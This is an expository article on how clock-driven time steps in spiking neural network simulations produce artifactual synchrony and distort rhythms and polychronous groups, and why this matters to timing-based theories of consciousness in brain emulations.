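# Simulation time steps, artifactual synchrony and consciousness in spiking network emulations

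## How a spiking network is simulated, and why synchrony matters to some theories of consciousness

Neurons communicate mainly by sending each other spikes, electrical pulses that last about a millisecond. A spiking neural network is a mathematical model of many neurons, and a simulation of it is a computer program that uses the model's equations to calculate when each neuron spikes. Neuroscientists simulate circuits of a few hundred neurons as well as large pieces of cortex. A brain emulation would be a simulation detailed enough to reproduce the workings of a whole brain.

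The equations describe voltages that change continuously, but a digital computer performs one separate operation after another. Most simulators therefore use time steps of length h. They compute the state of the network at times 0, h, 2h and so on, and place every spike at one of these times. This rounding can make model neurons fire together when the equations have them fire at different times. Such joint firing is called artifactual synchrony because it comes from the numerical method and is absent from the model's exact solution. For most users of simulators this is a technical nuisance, but it matters to the philosophy of mind because some theories tie consciousness to the relative timing of spikes. Anyone who holds such a theory has to ask whether an emulation that runs in time steps would have the right timing.

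### The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron

The standard simple model of a spiking cell is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Between spikes its voltage V, measured from the resting level, obeys one equation:

dV/dt = −V/τ + I/C

Here I is the total input current, C is the capacitance of the cell membrane, and τ is the membrane time constant, equal to the membrane's resistance R times C. The first term makes the voltage leak back towards rest, and the second makes the neuron sum its input. *Integrating neural models using exact integration*, from the spiking network simulator NEST, explains that without the leak, a neuron that received an input too weak to make it fire would keep the extra voltage until its next spike, which real neurons do not do.

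The equation needs a separate rule to produce spikes. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron emits a spike, and its voltage drops at once to a reset value and stays there for a refractory period, during which the neuron cannot fire. A spike in this model has a time but no height or duration, so its timing is all that one neuron passes on to another.

A spike reaches its target after a synaptic delay, which represents the time a real pulse takes to travel and cross the junction between two cells. On arrival, it starts a synaptic current. This current is commonly modelled with the alpha function, which gives its value at time t after arrival as w · (t/τ_syn) · e^(1 − t/τ_syn). The current peaks at w, the strength of the synapse, at time τ_syn and then decays. A positive w pushes the target towards its threshold, and a negative w pushes it away.

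An example with numbers shows how the parts fit together. Take a neuron with a time constant of 10 ms, a capacitance of 250 pF and a constant input of 575 pA, the values in NEST's *Artificial synchrony in discrete-time simulations*. The resistance is then 40 megaohms, and the input drives the voltage towards a steady state of 23 mV. With a reset value of 0 mV the voltage after a spike is

V(t) = 23 · (1 − e^(−t/10))

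with t in milliseconds. The threshold lies at 20 mV. Setting V equal to 20 gives e^(−t/10) = 3/23, and so a firing period of 10 ln(23/3), about 20.37 ms, or some 49 spikes a second. A refractory period simply adds to this; the 0.25 ms in NEST's example makes it 20.62 ms.

The voltage rises more slowly as it nears threshold, from 2.3 mV per millisecond just after the reset to 0.3 mV per millisecond at threshold. An extra 0.03 mV near threshold therefore makes the neuron spike about 0.1 ms earlier. Such timing shifts then disturb the voltages of other neurons through the synapses.

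### Two ways of moving the network forward

Brette, Rudolph and colleagues, in *Simulation of networks of spiking neurons*, describe a model neuron as a hybrid system, whose state follows a continuous equation until a discrete event interrupts it. Simulators update neurons either at regular ticks of a clock or when events occur.

In a clock-driven simulation, one cycle runs as follows.

1. The program advances the voltage and the synaptic currents of every neuron from time t to time t + h.
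2. It adds the effect of all spikes due to arrive at t + h.
3. It compares every voltage with the threshold.
4. Where a voltage has reached the threshold, it records a spike at t + h, resets the neuron and starts the refractory period.
5. It files each new spike for delivery in a later time slot, as many slots ahead as the delay contains steps, and begins again.

For the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, the first operation can be exact. The equations are linear, so the program can advance the state from one grid point to the next with a matrix it computes once at the start. The errors come from checking the threshold only at the grid points. With a step of 0.1 ms, the neuron in the example is just below threshold at 20.3 ms and just above it at 20.4 ms, so the program records its spike at 20.4 ms. With a step of 1 ms, it records the spike at 21 ms. Any other neuron that crosses the threshold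 within the same step gets the same spike time. Brette and colleagues also point out that this kind of simulator can miss a spike entirely if the voltage rises above the threshold and falls back between two grid points.

An event-driven simulation keeps a list, sorted by time, of the spikes that neurons are due to emit and the spikes that are on their way to a target, instead of advancing in fixed time steps.

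1. The program takes the earliest event from the list.
2. It calculates the state of the neuron concerned at exactly that time, in one leap from that neuron's previous event.
3. If the event is an arriving spike, the program adds its effect. If the neuron itself is due to fire, the program resets it and enters an arrival for each target, at the time of the spike plus the delay.
4. It works out afresh when the neuron will next reach threshold, and corrects the list.

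Every entry for future firing except the earliest is provisional, because an arriving spike can advance, postpone or cancel it. The example neuron's entry would be 10 ln(23/3) ms, to as many digits as the computer stores.

Clocks are still used for two reasons. First, an exact event-driven method needs an explicit solution of the neuron's equations, and the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, the classic description of how ion channels produce a spike, have none. An emulation that modelled ion channels could not use the method in its exact form. Second, an event-driven method can require more computation. A clock with a step of 0.1 ms updates each neuron 10,000 times per simulated second, even if nothing happens to it. But a cortical neuron may have 10,000 synapses, and Brette and colleagues take 1 spike a second as a possible average rate in cortex. At that rate, about 10,000 spikes would reach the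 neuron each second, and an event-driven program has to process each of them, with more computation per operation. Hybrid methods keep the clock but compute spike times between its ticks.

### A measure of synchrony

Neurons are synchronous when they fire at the same time, or nearly so. Simulation studies often put a number on this through the voltages. NEST takes its measure, Σ, from Hansel, Mato and colleagues (1998), in *On Numerical Simulations of Integrate-and-Fire Neural Networks*, who used a small network in which every neuron excites every other:

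Σ = Δ_N / Δ

Δ_N is the variance over time of the voltage averaged over all N neurons. Δ is the variance over time of each neuron's own voltage, averaged over the neurons. If all the voltages rise and fall together, their average varies as much as each one does, and Σ is 1. If they vary independently, their fluctuations largely cancel in the average and Σ falls to 1/N, which is 0.008 for the 128 neurons in NEST's example. Between these extremes, for neurons of equal variance whose voltages have an average pairwise correlation ρ, Σ equals ρ + (1 − ρ)/N, which is approximately ρ in a large network.

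This makes Σ convenient but a little blunt. If each half of a network is perfectly synchronous, but the voltages in one half mirror those in the other, the overall average is flat and Σ is zero. Σ also cannot distinguish artifactual synchrony from genuine synchrony, which the equations of many networks produce. Telling them apart requires comparing the simulation with the exact solution, or something very close to it.

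### Theories that need the timing

The best-known timing-based theory of consciousness addresses the binding problem, which is how a person sees one object when different areas of the visual cortex respond to its colour, shape and motion. Crick and Koch (1990), in *Towards a neurobiological theory of consciousness*, proposed that attention binds these neurons by synchronising their spikes in gamma-band oscillations, at around 40 Hz, and that this produces awareness of the object. *Temporal binding and the neural correlates of sensory awareness* (2001) argues more specifically that synchrony precise to within milliseconds may be crucial for conscious processing.

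Crick and Koch offered their proposal as a sketch. Part of its support came from recordings in cats. The oscillations of two neurons 7 mm apart were more closely correlated when a single bar moved across the visual field than when two separate bars did. This result fits the idea of binding well, but it is weaker evidence about consciousness because most of the cats were under light anaesthesia and nobody knew how aware they were.

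The dynamic core hypothesis is less directly connected with timing. In *Consciousness and complexity*, Tononi and Edelman (1998) held that the neural process behind conscious experience must be both integrated and highly differentiated. *Sleep Neuroimaging and Models of Consciousness* describes this process as a shifting group of neurons in the cortex and thalamus that interact more strongly with one another than with other neurons, and that can take on many different activity patterns.

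That definition doesn't include simultaneous spikes, but spike timing affects the interactions because a spike's effect on its target depends on when it arrives. Too much synchrony would harm such a core. *Neural Synchrony and Network Dynamics in Social Interaction* notes that neural complexity, which is associated with such a core, can be low when a system's parts are either completely independent or completely dependent. A network with Σ near 1 has a very small repertoire of states. So artifactual synchrony might give someone who accepts temporal binding a false sign of consciousness, but under the dynamic core hypothesis it could eliminate consciousness that would otherwise be present.

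Experiments have supported the general idea of integration with differentiation. *Consciousness and complexity*, a review by Sarasso, Casali and colleagues (2021), collected 182 studies that applied measures of brain complexity to sleep, anaesthesia, brain injury and other conditions. Every study that compared conscious and unconscious states found the measures reliable. But these studies used methods such as electroencephalography and functional magnetic resonance imaging, which record the pooled activity of many neurons, so they don't show how precisely individual spikes must be timed.

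### What a theory of firing rates would require

On a rate theory, by contrast, only the number of spikes each neuron emits per second matters. Suppose two neurons each fire 40 times a second. In one case their spikes coincide; in the other, each spike of the second neuron falls midway between two spikes of the first, 12.5 ms after the earlier one. On the rate theory, the two cases are equivalent. On the temporal binding theory, the first pair may belong to one perceived object, while the second pair does not, or at least not because of this firing. An emulation that got every rate right but scrambled the timing would therefore preserve everything that matters on the rate theory, but on the binding theory it could lack the unified percepts of the brain it copied. An emulation that artificially synchronized neurons might bind together things that the brain represents as separate.

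Simulations confirm that firing rates are much easier to get right than spike times. Brette and colleagues fed the same random input to a single leaky integrate-and-fire neuron in clock-driven runs, with steps of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 ms, and in an event-driven run. Individual spikes came late, disappeared or were added, but the firing statistics stayed the same over long periods. They then connected 225 such neurons, each to all the others. Timing-based theories are concerned with the moments when all or most of the network fires at once, and in this network those moments could shift, vanish or newly appear depending on the method and the step.

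The two kinds of theory are not fully separate, however, because spike timing can affect firing rates. Crick and Koch observed that spikes arriving together have a larger effect on the receiving cell than the same number of scattered spikes, so a change in timing at one stage can become a change in rate at the next. In many models of learning, a synapse grows stronger or weaker depending on whether its input arrives before or after the receiving neuron fires, and a time grid can blur that order. When Brette and colleagues gave a neuron 1,000 synapses of this type, differences in precision changed even its average firing rate. The time step therefore also matters to a rate theorist who wants an emulation that learns.

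Timing-based theories do not by themselves settle whether any simulation could be conscious. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) recast much of the dispute over machine consciousness as one about grain, or how finely one must describe a system to capture what consciousness depends on. A description by firing rates is coarser than one by spike times, but both describe what the network computes, and a computer can in principle match either. Chandaria and colleagues place physical causal structure below the computational level, and a computer may not share that structure with a brain even when it runs the right algorithm.

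These differences of grain lead to three views of what a faithful simulation needs. The first is that a fixed time step will do if it is small enough that timing errors don't matter. The second is that spike times should not be rounded to any grid, so the simulator must compute the time of each spike between grid points and transmit that exact value. The third is that no stepwise computation is sufficient, however accurate its spike times, because a conscious system must have physical states that themselves change continuously.

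## How a time grid creates synchrony that the equations do not have

All three views are responses to the same numerical fault, which can occur with only two neurons. NEST's *Simulations with precise spike times* explains that a standard clock-driven run places both the spike and the reset at the first grid point after the threshold crossing. A slightly late spike would be a minor error by itself, but the late reset has a lasting effect because it gives all neurons that crossed threshold during the same step the same voltage at the same time.

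### How two neurons lose their difference

Take two copies of the neuron in the earlier example, A and B. A steady input drives each towards 23 mV, the threshold is 20 mV, and there is no refractory period. Nothing connects the two. A starts from the reset value at time 0, and B is 0.3 ms ahead, which puts it at 0.68 mV. (This pair is an illustration calculated from the equation, not a published experiment.)

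In the exact solution, B reaches threshold at 20.07 ms and A at 20.37 ms, and they stay 0.3 ms apart in every later cycle. As the voltages rise, the leak shrinks the difference between them from 0.68 mV to about 0.09 mV. But near threshold the voltage climbs by only 0.3 mV per millisecond, so A still needs 0.3 ms to climb the last 0.09 mV. B resets first, and by the time A resets 0.3 ms later, B has climbed to 0.68 mV again.

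With a step of 1 ms, the program does the following.

1. At 20 ms it finds A at 19.89 mV and B at 19.98 mV. Both are below threshold, so it records no spike.
2. At 21 ms it finds A at 20.18 mV and B at 20.27 mV. Both are above threshold.
3. It records a spike at 21 ms for each neuron and sets both voltages to 0.
4. From here on the two neurons have the same voltage, the same input and the same equation. They spike together at 42 ms, 63 ms and so on for good.

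The 0.08 mV difference between them at 21 ms was the only remaining trace of B's head start, and the reset erases it. *On Dynamics of Integrate-and-Fire Neural Networks with Conductance Based Synapses* (Cessac and Viéville, 2007) describes this as a collapse, in which the reset maps a whole interval of voltages to one point and all trajectories through that point have the same future. In continuous time, a neuron with smooth input resets the instant it reaches the threshold, so neurons with different voltages never reset together.

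The grid can also widen a gap. If B had been 0.5 ms ahead, it would have crossed at 19.87 ms. The program would have recorded its spike at 20 ms and A's at 21 ms, doubling the gap. In general, two crossings separated by a time d shorter than the step h fall into the same step with probability 1 − d/h and into neighbouring steps with probability d/h. The recorded gap is therefore either 0 or h, and its average is d.

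So rounding alone has no bias towards synchrony. The bias can arise afterwards, because interactions between neurons can still change a recorded gap of h, but a recorded gap of 0 stays 0 for as long as the two neurons receive the same input. Under the exact equations, two identical neurons that start apart and receive the same smooth excitatory input may draw closer and closer, but they never coincide exactly.

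### Two neurons that should drift apart

A grid can also keep neurons synchronized when they are not identical. Suppose A has a drive of 23.00 mV and B has a drive of 23.04 mV. They start together, again without any connection or refractory period. A's period is 20.37 ms, as before, and the same formula gives 20.25 ms for B. B gains 0.115 ms on A in each cycle, so after about 3.6 seconds it is a whole spike ahead and the pair has passed through every possible phase relation.

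On a grid, each period becomes the next higher multiple of the step:

| Step | Period of A | Period of B | Time for B to gain one spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 21 ms | 21 ms | never |
| 0.1 ms | 20.4 ms | 20.3 ms | 4.1 s |
| 1/32 ms | 20.375 ms | 20.281 ms | 4.4 s |
| 0.01 ms | 20.37 ms | 20.26 ms | 3.8 s |
| exact solution | 20.369 ms | 20.254 ms | 3.6 s |

With a step of 1 ms, the neurons appear locked. Σ for the pair is almost 1, whereas the exact solution over a full cycle of drift gives 0.5, the value for two unrelated voltages. At 1 ms, every drive between about 22.79 and 23.13 mV produces a period of 21 ms, so any number of neurons with drives in that band would fire in lockstep if they started together. At 0.1 ms, the corresponding band runs only from 22.99 to 23.02 mV. B lies just outside it, so the drift returns.

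In the row for 1/32 ms, the drift is further from the exact value than at 0.1 ms, even though the step is less than a third as long. This can happen because the error in any one interval depends on where the crossing falls within its step. A smaller step lowers the largest possible error, but the actual error in a given case may still go up. Someone who ran this pair at 0.1 ms and at 1/32 ms would get 4.1 and 4.4 seconds, might conclude from the rough agreement that the result had settled, and would be wrong by about a fifth.

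Rounding also slows the neurons' firing. With a 1 ms step, A falls another 0.63 ms behind the exact solution in each cycle, and after 32 cycles, or two-thirds of a second, it is a whole spike behind. *Precise spike timing with exact subthreshold integration in discrete time network simulations* (Morrison, Hake and colleagues) plots this growing error for a neuron with constant input and a 1 ms step. The program solved the equation exactly between grid points, so all of the error came from how it handled spikes.

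### What happens when the neurons are coupled

In 1998, Hansel and colleagues tested two standard methods of advancing a differential equation in simulations of large networks of integrate-and-fire neurons. The Euler method extends the slope at the beginning of a step in a straight line, so that V(t + h) = V(t) + h · V′(t). The second-order Runge-Kutta method averages that slope with an estimate of the slope at the end of the step, and is much more accurate on smooth curves. But with either method, the networks synchronised correctly only when the time step was very small.

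In their diagnosis, as Cessac and Viéville summarise it, a neuron that fires between two grid points gets the wrong spike time, which causes an error in its own voltage after the reset. The synapses then pass the error on to other neurons.

Suppose the example neuron receives input through a synapse whose current peaks at 2 pA, 1.65 ms after a spike arrives. The charge from one spike then raises the neuron's voltage by at most 0.036 mV. If the neuron is just below threshold, that is enough to make it fire about 0.1 ms earlier. One neuron's rounding error can thus change the time step in which another neuron fires.

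Excitation also brings threshold crossings closer together. Two neurons that are 0.03 mV apart just below threshold normally cross it 0.1 ms apart. If 35 spikes reach both neurons simultaneously through synapses with a peak of 5 pA, the extra current reaches 175 pA, the voltages rise by 1 mV per millisecond instead of 0.3, and the crossings are only 0.03 ms apart. The exact equations produce this effect too. But on a grid of 0.1 ms, two crossings 0.03 ms apart fall into the same step about 70% of the time, and then the reset makes the neurons identical.

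The effect can reinforce itself. Neurons that reset together send their next spikes at the same grid point. If the delays are equal, these spikes also arrive together, and their combined input pushes the threshold crossings of other neurons closer together in time than scattered spikes would.

### The demonstration with 128 neurons

Morrison, Straube and colleagues rebuilt the network of Hansel and colleagues from neurons of the type used in the examples here (*Exact Subthreshold Integration with Continuous Spike Times in Discrete-Time Neural Network Simulations*, 2007). NEST offers a script that repeats the test. Each of the 128 neurons receives a constant current of 575 pA and no other external input. Every neuron excites all the neurons, including itself, so they all receive exactly the same synaptic current. The synaptic delay and the refractory period are both 0.25 ms.

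The starting voltages spread the neurons evenly over half of a firing cycle, with neighbours 0.08 ms apart. The time step is 1/32 ms, or 0.031 ms, so neighbours begin about two and a half steps apart and no two neurons share a step. With a step of 1 ms, twelve or thirteen neurons would share each step. Without coupling, the neurons would keep this spread, and Σ would stay at about a quarter.

The script then increases the strength of the synapses from 0 to 5 pA in increments of 0.2 pA. At 5 pA, simultaneous spikes from all 128 neurons would produce a current that peaks at 640 pA, more than the constant input. For each strength, the script simulates 10 seconds, ignores the first five so that the network can settle, and calculates Σ from voltages sampled every millisecond during the last five.

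It does this twice for each strength, once with grid-constrained spikes and once with off-grid spikes, whose times the program computes between the grid points. Both runs use the same parameters, starting voltages and step, so any difference between the two curves of Σ must come from how the spikes are handled.

Morrison and colleagues found that the grid-constrained network had a considerable error in synchrony even with a step of 1/32 ms, less than a third of the customary 0.1 ms. They measured this error against an off-grid simulation with a step of about 0.001 ms. Another off-grid method accurately reproduced the synchrony of this reference with a step of 0.25 ms, eight times as long as the grid-constrained step.

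They measured the error as the root mean square, over all coupling strengths, of the relative deviation of Σ from the reference. At the same step size, the off-grid method was easily ten times as accurate as the other. An error of about 1% required the spike times of a single neuron to be correct to within 0.01 ms. Rounding up to a grid delays a spike by half a step on average, so this accuracy corresponds to a step of roughly 0.02 ms, finer than the one in the demonstration.

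These figures are root mean squares, so they give the size of the error in Σ but not its direction. They also average over coupling strengths at which the network was nearly asynchronous and the error disappeared, so they understate the error in the more synchronous networks. The disappearance of the error in nearly asynchronous networks fits the mechanism. With so small a step, the grid pulls together only neurons whose spikes the coupling has already brought close to one another, not neurons whose spikes are spread across the whole cycle. On a theory of temporal binding, the neurons that the coupling has brought close are the ones whose timing matters.

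In another comparison, Morrison and colleagues chose the steps so that both methods gave a single neuron the same spike-time error, but the grid-constrained network still had the larger error in synchrony. A likely reason is that a grid rounds every neuron's spikes to the same set of times. When the spikes of many neurons move to the same grid point, their errors do not cancel in the average voltage as errors that differ from neuron to neuron partly would.

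### Why halving the step only halves the error

The error of a first-order method such as Euler's is proportional to the time step h. The error of a second-order method is proportional to h², so halving the step cuts the error to a quarter, and with a fourth-order method it cuts the error to a sixteenth. One might therefore hope that a higher-order method would remove the artifact without a much smaller step.

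Shelley and Tao (2001), in *Efficient and Accurate Time-Stepping Schemes for Integrate-and-Fire Neuronal Networks*, explain why this fails. Let a neuron fire at some moment within a step, and let the next grid point come a time A · h later, where A is a fraction between 0 and 1. By then the true voltage has already started to climb again, and to a good approximation it equals

V_reset + A · h · V′

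where V′ is the slope just after the reset. The program instead sets the voltage to V_reset. It makes an error of A · h · V′, which is proportional to h.

In the example neuron, the voltage rises at 2.3 mV per millisecond after a reset. With a step of 1 ms, the grid point comes 0.63 ms after the true crossing, and the program discards about 1.4 mV. With a step of 0.1 ms, the delay is 0.03 ms and the loss is 0.07 mV. A more accurate method between spikes cannot recover this voltage, because the error occurs at the spike. With a smaller step, the neuron still fires about as often, and each reset adds an error proportional to h.

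Spike times follow the same rule. If the true crossing occurs a time δ after the start of a step of length h, the program records it at the end of the step, so the error is h − δ. This error is at most h, and it averages h/2 if crossings are equally likely anywhere in the step. The maximum and the average are both proportional to h, so halving the step halves them. An individual error may shrink by more or less than half, or even grow, as the pair with slightly different drives showed.

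Shelley and Tao tested the argument on a ring of 128 identical neurons that excited one another, near neighbours more strongly than distant ones. All received the same slowly varying input for one second, and each fired about 11 times. Shelley and Tao compared the final voltages with those from a highly accurate run. The standard second-order and fourth-order Runge-Kutta methods did no better than a first-order one, and their errors fell in direct proportion to the step. To get voltages correct to six digits, a first-order method would need a step of one nanosecond, or a billion updates per neuron for each simulated second, compared with ten thousand at a step of 0.1 ms.

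Morrison and colleagues also tried a partial fix in simulations of a single neuron. They let the neuron process each incoming spike at its exact time, but still rounded its own spikes to the grid. Its spike times were hardly more accurate than those of a neuron with both incoming and outgoing spikes rounded.

Korcsak-Gorzo, Linssen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Phenomenological modeling of diverse and heterogeneous synaptic dynamics at natural density* that artifactual synchrony vanishes as the time step approaches zero, but the simulation takes longer with every reduction. If the error shrinks in proportion to the step, each further decimal digit of accuracy requires ten times as many updates. Many simulators can therefore interpolate instead, using the voltages at either end of a step to estimate when the voltage crossed threshold.

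### Noise and sparse connections

The network of Hansel and colleagues is close to a worst case because its neurons are identical, they all excite one another, and there is no noise. Cessac and Viéville object that conclusions from such a network do not carry over directly to others. In their own mathematical analysis, which allows any pattern of connections, the network can amplify or damp a small timing error, depending on the strengths of the synapses.

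The lack of noise matters most, because two neurons stay together after a shared reset only if nothing affects them differently. If each receives its own random input, they separate again, since even a tiny difference in voltage near threshold shifts a spike. Two mathematical studies of spiking networks on a time grid conclude that noise removes the artificial synchronisation. *Statistics of spike trains in conductance-based neural networks* (2011) adds noise to the voltage and to the reset value, and states that this is enough. *Spike train statistics and Gibbs distributions* (2013) states the same for noise in the voltage alone.

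Without noise, the grid can also make a network's activity periodic in the long run, even if the network does not look synchronous. According to the 2011 study, the deterministic networks it considers almost always settle into a pattern that repeats exactly. The pattern gets longer as the time step gets smaller, and for some synaptic strengths it may be too long for any computer to run.

Even with noise, spikes still fall on the grid. If two independent neurons each fire 50 times a second, their spikes land on the same grid point by chance an average of 2.5 times a second with a step of 1 ms, and once every four seconds with a step of 0.1 ms. In continuous time, exact coincidences between independent neurons practically never occur. So anyone who counts simultaneous spikes in a simulation has to allow for the width of the step, even when noise has prevented permanent locking.

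Sparse connections help in a similar way, because they give each neuron a different input. Morrison and colleagues also simulated a network of 10,240 excitatory and 2,560 inhibitory neurons, in which each possible connection had a one in ten chance of existing. Each neuron therefore has about 1,280 inputs and shares only about 128 of them with any given other neuron. If two neurons reset at the same grid point, the next spikes they receive will soon make their membrane potentials differ.

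Each neuron received only a constant current, yet the network fired irregularly, at about 13 spikes a second per neuron, because its dynamics were chaotic. In a chaotic network tiny differences grow quickly, so even adding the same numbers in a different order soon produces completely different spike trains. This growth works against artifactual synchrony, which depends on differences disappearing. It also means that no time step, however small, reproduces the exact spike trains for long. Morrison and colleagues concluded that for such a network any step is as good as any other if it preserves the relevant large-scale measures. But they used the network to compare speed and memory, and did not report how its synchrony changed with the step.

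Outside input can also correct errors. *EvtSNN* compares the event-driven simulator EvtSNN with Brian2, a widely used simulator, run in clock-driven mode. Sometimes a spike occurred in one program but not the other, and the voltages diverged. They later converged again, probably because the leak erased the difference while both neurons received the same input. The overall spike patterns were mostly similar, but a time step of 1 ms changed them.

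A realistic network is still not safe from these artifacts at every time step. Modellers may place delays on a grid as well as spike times, and in *Reproducing Polychronization* delays in whole milliseconds caused synchronisation artifacts even with a step of 0.1 ms. A noisy network can also have strong common rhythms, which bring many threshold crossings close together in every cycle. For chaotic networks, NEST's *Questions and answers about precise neurons* recommends judging a method by measures of the whole network's activity and not by individual spikes, and cites the synchrony error found by Hansel and colleagues as a case where such a measure failed.

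## How a coarse step shifts or destroys rhythms and spike patterns

Artifactual synchrony is the best-documented error caused by a time grid, but a coarse step can also change a rhythm's frequency and multiply or remove repeating spike patterns. In principle, it could also break up synchrony that the equations produce. The fullest study of such effects is *Reproducing Polychronization*, in which Pauli, Weidel, Kunkel and Morrison (2018) rebuilt a well-known network by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich. He had used it in 2006 to introduce polychronization, a kind of precisely timed firing that he linked to cognition, attention and consciousness.

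### Polychronous groups

A polychronous group is a set of neurons that fire one after another in a fixed temporal pattern because of the delays in their connections. Suppose neurons A, B and C all connect to D, with delays of 10, 6 and 1 ms. If they fire simultaneously, their spikes reach D at different times and may have little effect. But if A fires at 0 ms, B at 4 ms and C at 9 ms, all three spikes arrive at 10 ms and D fires. D's spike can then arrive with others at another neuron, and so on down a chain. The pattern therefore depends on spikes arriving synchronously, even though the neurons fire at different times.

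Izhikevich's network has 800 excitatory and 200 inhibitory neurons, each with 100 targets. Excitatory connections have delays of 1 to 20 ms, in whole milliseconds, and each excitatory neuron has five connections at each delay. The strengths of these connections change with spike timing. To keep the network active, the program picks a random neuron every millisecond and makes it fire. A full run covers five hours of simulated time.

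A second program then searches the network's learned connections for polychronous groups. It picks three neurons with strong synapses onto the same target, simulates the firing that follows when their spikes reach that target together, and counts the resulting chain as a group if it is at least seven layers long. Pauli and colleagues found no scientific justification for the number seven. Lowering it to five raised the count for one network from 4,305 to 27,116, and raising it to ten reduced the count to 608. The absolute number of groups therefore means little, though counts from the same program under the same rule are still comparable.

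### Why voltages reached 1,000 mV

The neurons in this network are not leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. They follow a model of Izhikevich's with two equations:

dv/dt = 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − u + I

du/dt = a(bv − u)

Here v is the voltage in millivolts, t is time in milliseconds, I is the input, and u is a recovery variable that holds the voltage down after a spike. When v reaches 30 mV, the neuron spikes, v drops to a reset value, and u increases by a fixed amount d.

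The squared term makes the voltage rise faster and faster during a spike, so the straight-line steps of the Euler method become very inaccurate there. The original program uses a step of 1 ms. It advances v in two half-steps of 0.5 ms and u once per step, and only then checks whether the neuron has fired. If u and I are left out, a voltage of −20 mV goes to 8 mV after the first half-step and 99 mV after the second. A voltage of 20 mV, still below threshold, goes to 148 mV and then to 1,026 mV. Pauli and colleagues found that voltages in the network frequently reached about 1,000 mV.

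The reset discards the excess voltage, but only after the program has used it to update u. With the usual values for an excitatory neuron (a = 0.02, b = 0.2 and d = 8), an overshoot to 1,026 mV adds about 4.1 to u, while an overshoot to 99 mV adds 0.4. The neuron's recovery time therefore depends on where the rise of its last spike fell within the step. Under constant input, the intervals between spikes should be equal. In the original program, their coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 0.124. It fell to 0.004 when Pauli and colleagues divided each step into ten.

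The instability also magnified rounding errors. Pauli and colleagues had a version whose spikes matched the original's for several simulated hours and then diverged completely. To match the whole run exactly, they had to perform the operations in the original order, for example by computing (0.04v + 5)v instead of 0.04v² + 5v.

Izhikevich's choice of step was fairly common. In *Critical synchronization and 1/f noise in inhibitory/excitatory rich-club neural networks*, Aguilar-Velázquez and Guzmán-Vargas (2019) note that single neurons of this type are most accurate with steps below 0.5 ms. Yet four of the seven network models they list, by Izhikevich and others, have a step of 1 ms, and one model with integrate-and-fire neurons has a step of 4 ms.

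### Three versions of the network

The 1 ms step makes the integration unstable and confines spikes to a coarse grid. To separate the effects of these two problems, Pauli and colleagues compared three versions of the network. The first kept the original method. The second integrated the equations in steps of 0.1 ms but still emitted spikes and reset neurons only on the 1 ms grid. The third did everything in steps of 0.1 ms.

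| | Original | Finer integration, spikes on 1 ms grid | 0.1 ms throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing rate per neuron (spikes/s) | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.84 |
| Peak of the rhythm | about 40 Hz | about 27 Hz | about 25 Hz |
| Polychronous groups | 4,300 | 13,000 | 151 |
| Fano factor, 1 ms bins | 2.21 | 2.29 | 1.89 |
| Fano factor, 0.5 ms bins | 12.20 | 12.34 | 2.91 |
| Maximum synaptic weight | 10 mV | 10 mV | 85 mV |
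| Excitatory delays | multiples of 1 ms | multiples of 1 ms | multiples of 0.1 ms |

The first two versions have the same spike grid, weights and delays, so the drop from 40 to 27 Hz must come from the integration. Pauli and colleagues conclude that the gamma rhythm was an integration artifact. This matters to any theory that gives rhythms near 40 Hz a special role.

Rounding spike times could not have produced such a change. With steady input, a time grid lengthens the interval between spikes by less than one step and never shortens it. With a 1 ms step, a neuron that should fire every 37 ms, or 27 times a second, would still fire every 37 to 38 ms, not every 25 ms as in a 40 Hz rhythm.

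Rounding can still make a neuron's firing rate jump as the step changes. *Structure-Preserving Leaky Integrate-and-Fire Dynamics on Arbitrary Time Scales* (2026) shows that a longer step lengthens the interval between spikes as long as the number of steps per interval stays the same, but the interval suddenly shortens when that number falls by one. The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron whose true period is 20.37 ms fires every 21.0 ms with a step of 0.7 ms, but every 20.7 ms with a step of 0.9 ms.

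Better integration alone tripled the number of groups, so the unstable method had been suppressing patterns that the coarse grid would otherwise have allowed. Moving to 0.1 ms throughout then cut the number by a factor of almost 90, although the firing rate changed by only about 4%. Checking only firing rates would therefore have revealed little wrong with the coarse version.

Pauli and colleagues attribute most of the original groups to artifactual synchrony. The coarse delays could be one cause. A 1 ms grid allows only 20 possible delays, so two randomly chosen connections have about a one in 20 chance of sharing a delay. Delays in tenths of a millisecond can take 191 values, which makes exact coincidences much rarer. But spikes that arrive a few tenths of a millisecond apart can still add up, so this alone does not predict how far the number of groups falls.

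Learning could add to the effect. Brette and colleagues describe a neuron that receives three spikes during one time step and needs only the first two to fire. With exact times, the learning rule strengthens the first two synapses and weakens the third, whose spike came too late to contribute. A clock-driven program moves all three spikes to the end of the step, so the rule strengthens all three synapses. Over five simulated hours of learning, such errors could accumulate and leave the network with different connections.

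### What else changed with the step

The third version differs from the second in its synaptic weights as well as its time step. In Izhikevich's program, an arriving spike produces a current that lasts for one time step. With a step one tenth as long, the same current delivers one tenth of the charge. Pauli and colleagues therefore raised the maximum weight from 10 to 85 mV, so that one spike would have the same effect on the voltage as before and two simultaneous spikes through strong synapses would still make a neuron fire. They increased the weight changes from learning by the same factor.

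Without this correction, the finer network would have fired too little. In their own network, Aguilar-Velázquez and Guzmán-Vargas needed a weight of about 40 mV to reach 5 spikes a second at a 0.1 ms step, and a much smaller weight at coarser steps. If synchrony disappears when a modeller shortens the step without adjusting the weights, the cause could simply be that the synapses are effectively weaker.

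Pauli and colleagues made the delays finer, but they also drew the delays between excitatory neurons at random instead of giving each neuron exactly five connections per delay. When they randomized the delays but kept the original 1 ms step, the number of groups fell by about half, to 2,200, and the gamma rhythm disappeared. Random delays therefore seem unlikely to explain a ninetyfold fall in the number of groups, but they could explain the small shift from 27 to 25 Hz.

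The original network also has no single rhythm. In 100 runs of an exact copy with different random numbers, 87 produced a peak near 60 Hz and 13 produced one near 40 Hz. Pauli and colleagues then wrote a version that followed the same model and kept the 1 ms step, but generated its own random numbers and used more standard arithmetic in its synapses. In this version, 14 runs had the higher peak and 86 had the lower one. They did not find out why the proportions changed. The figures in the table come from runs with the lower peak.

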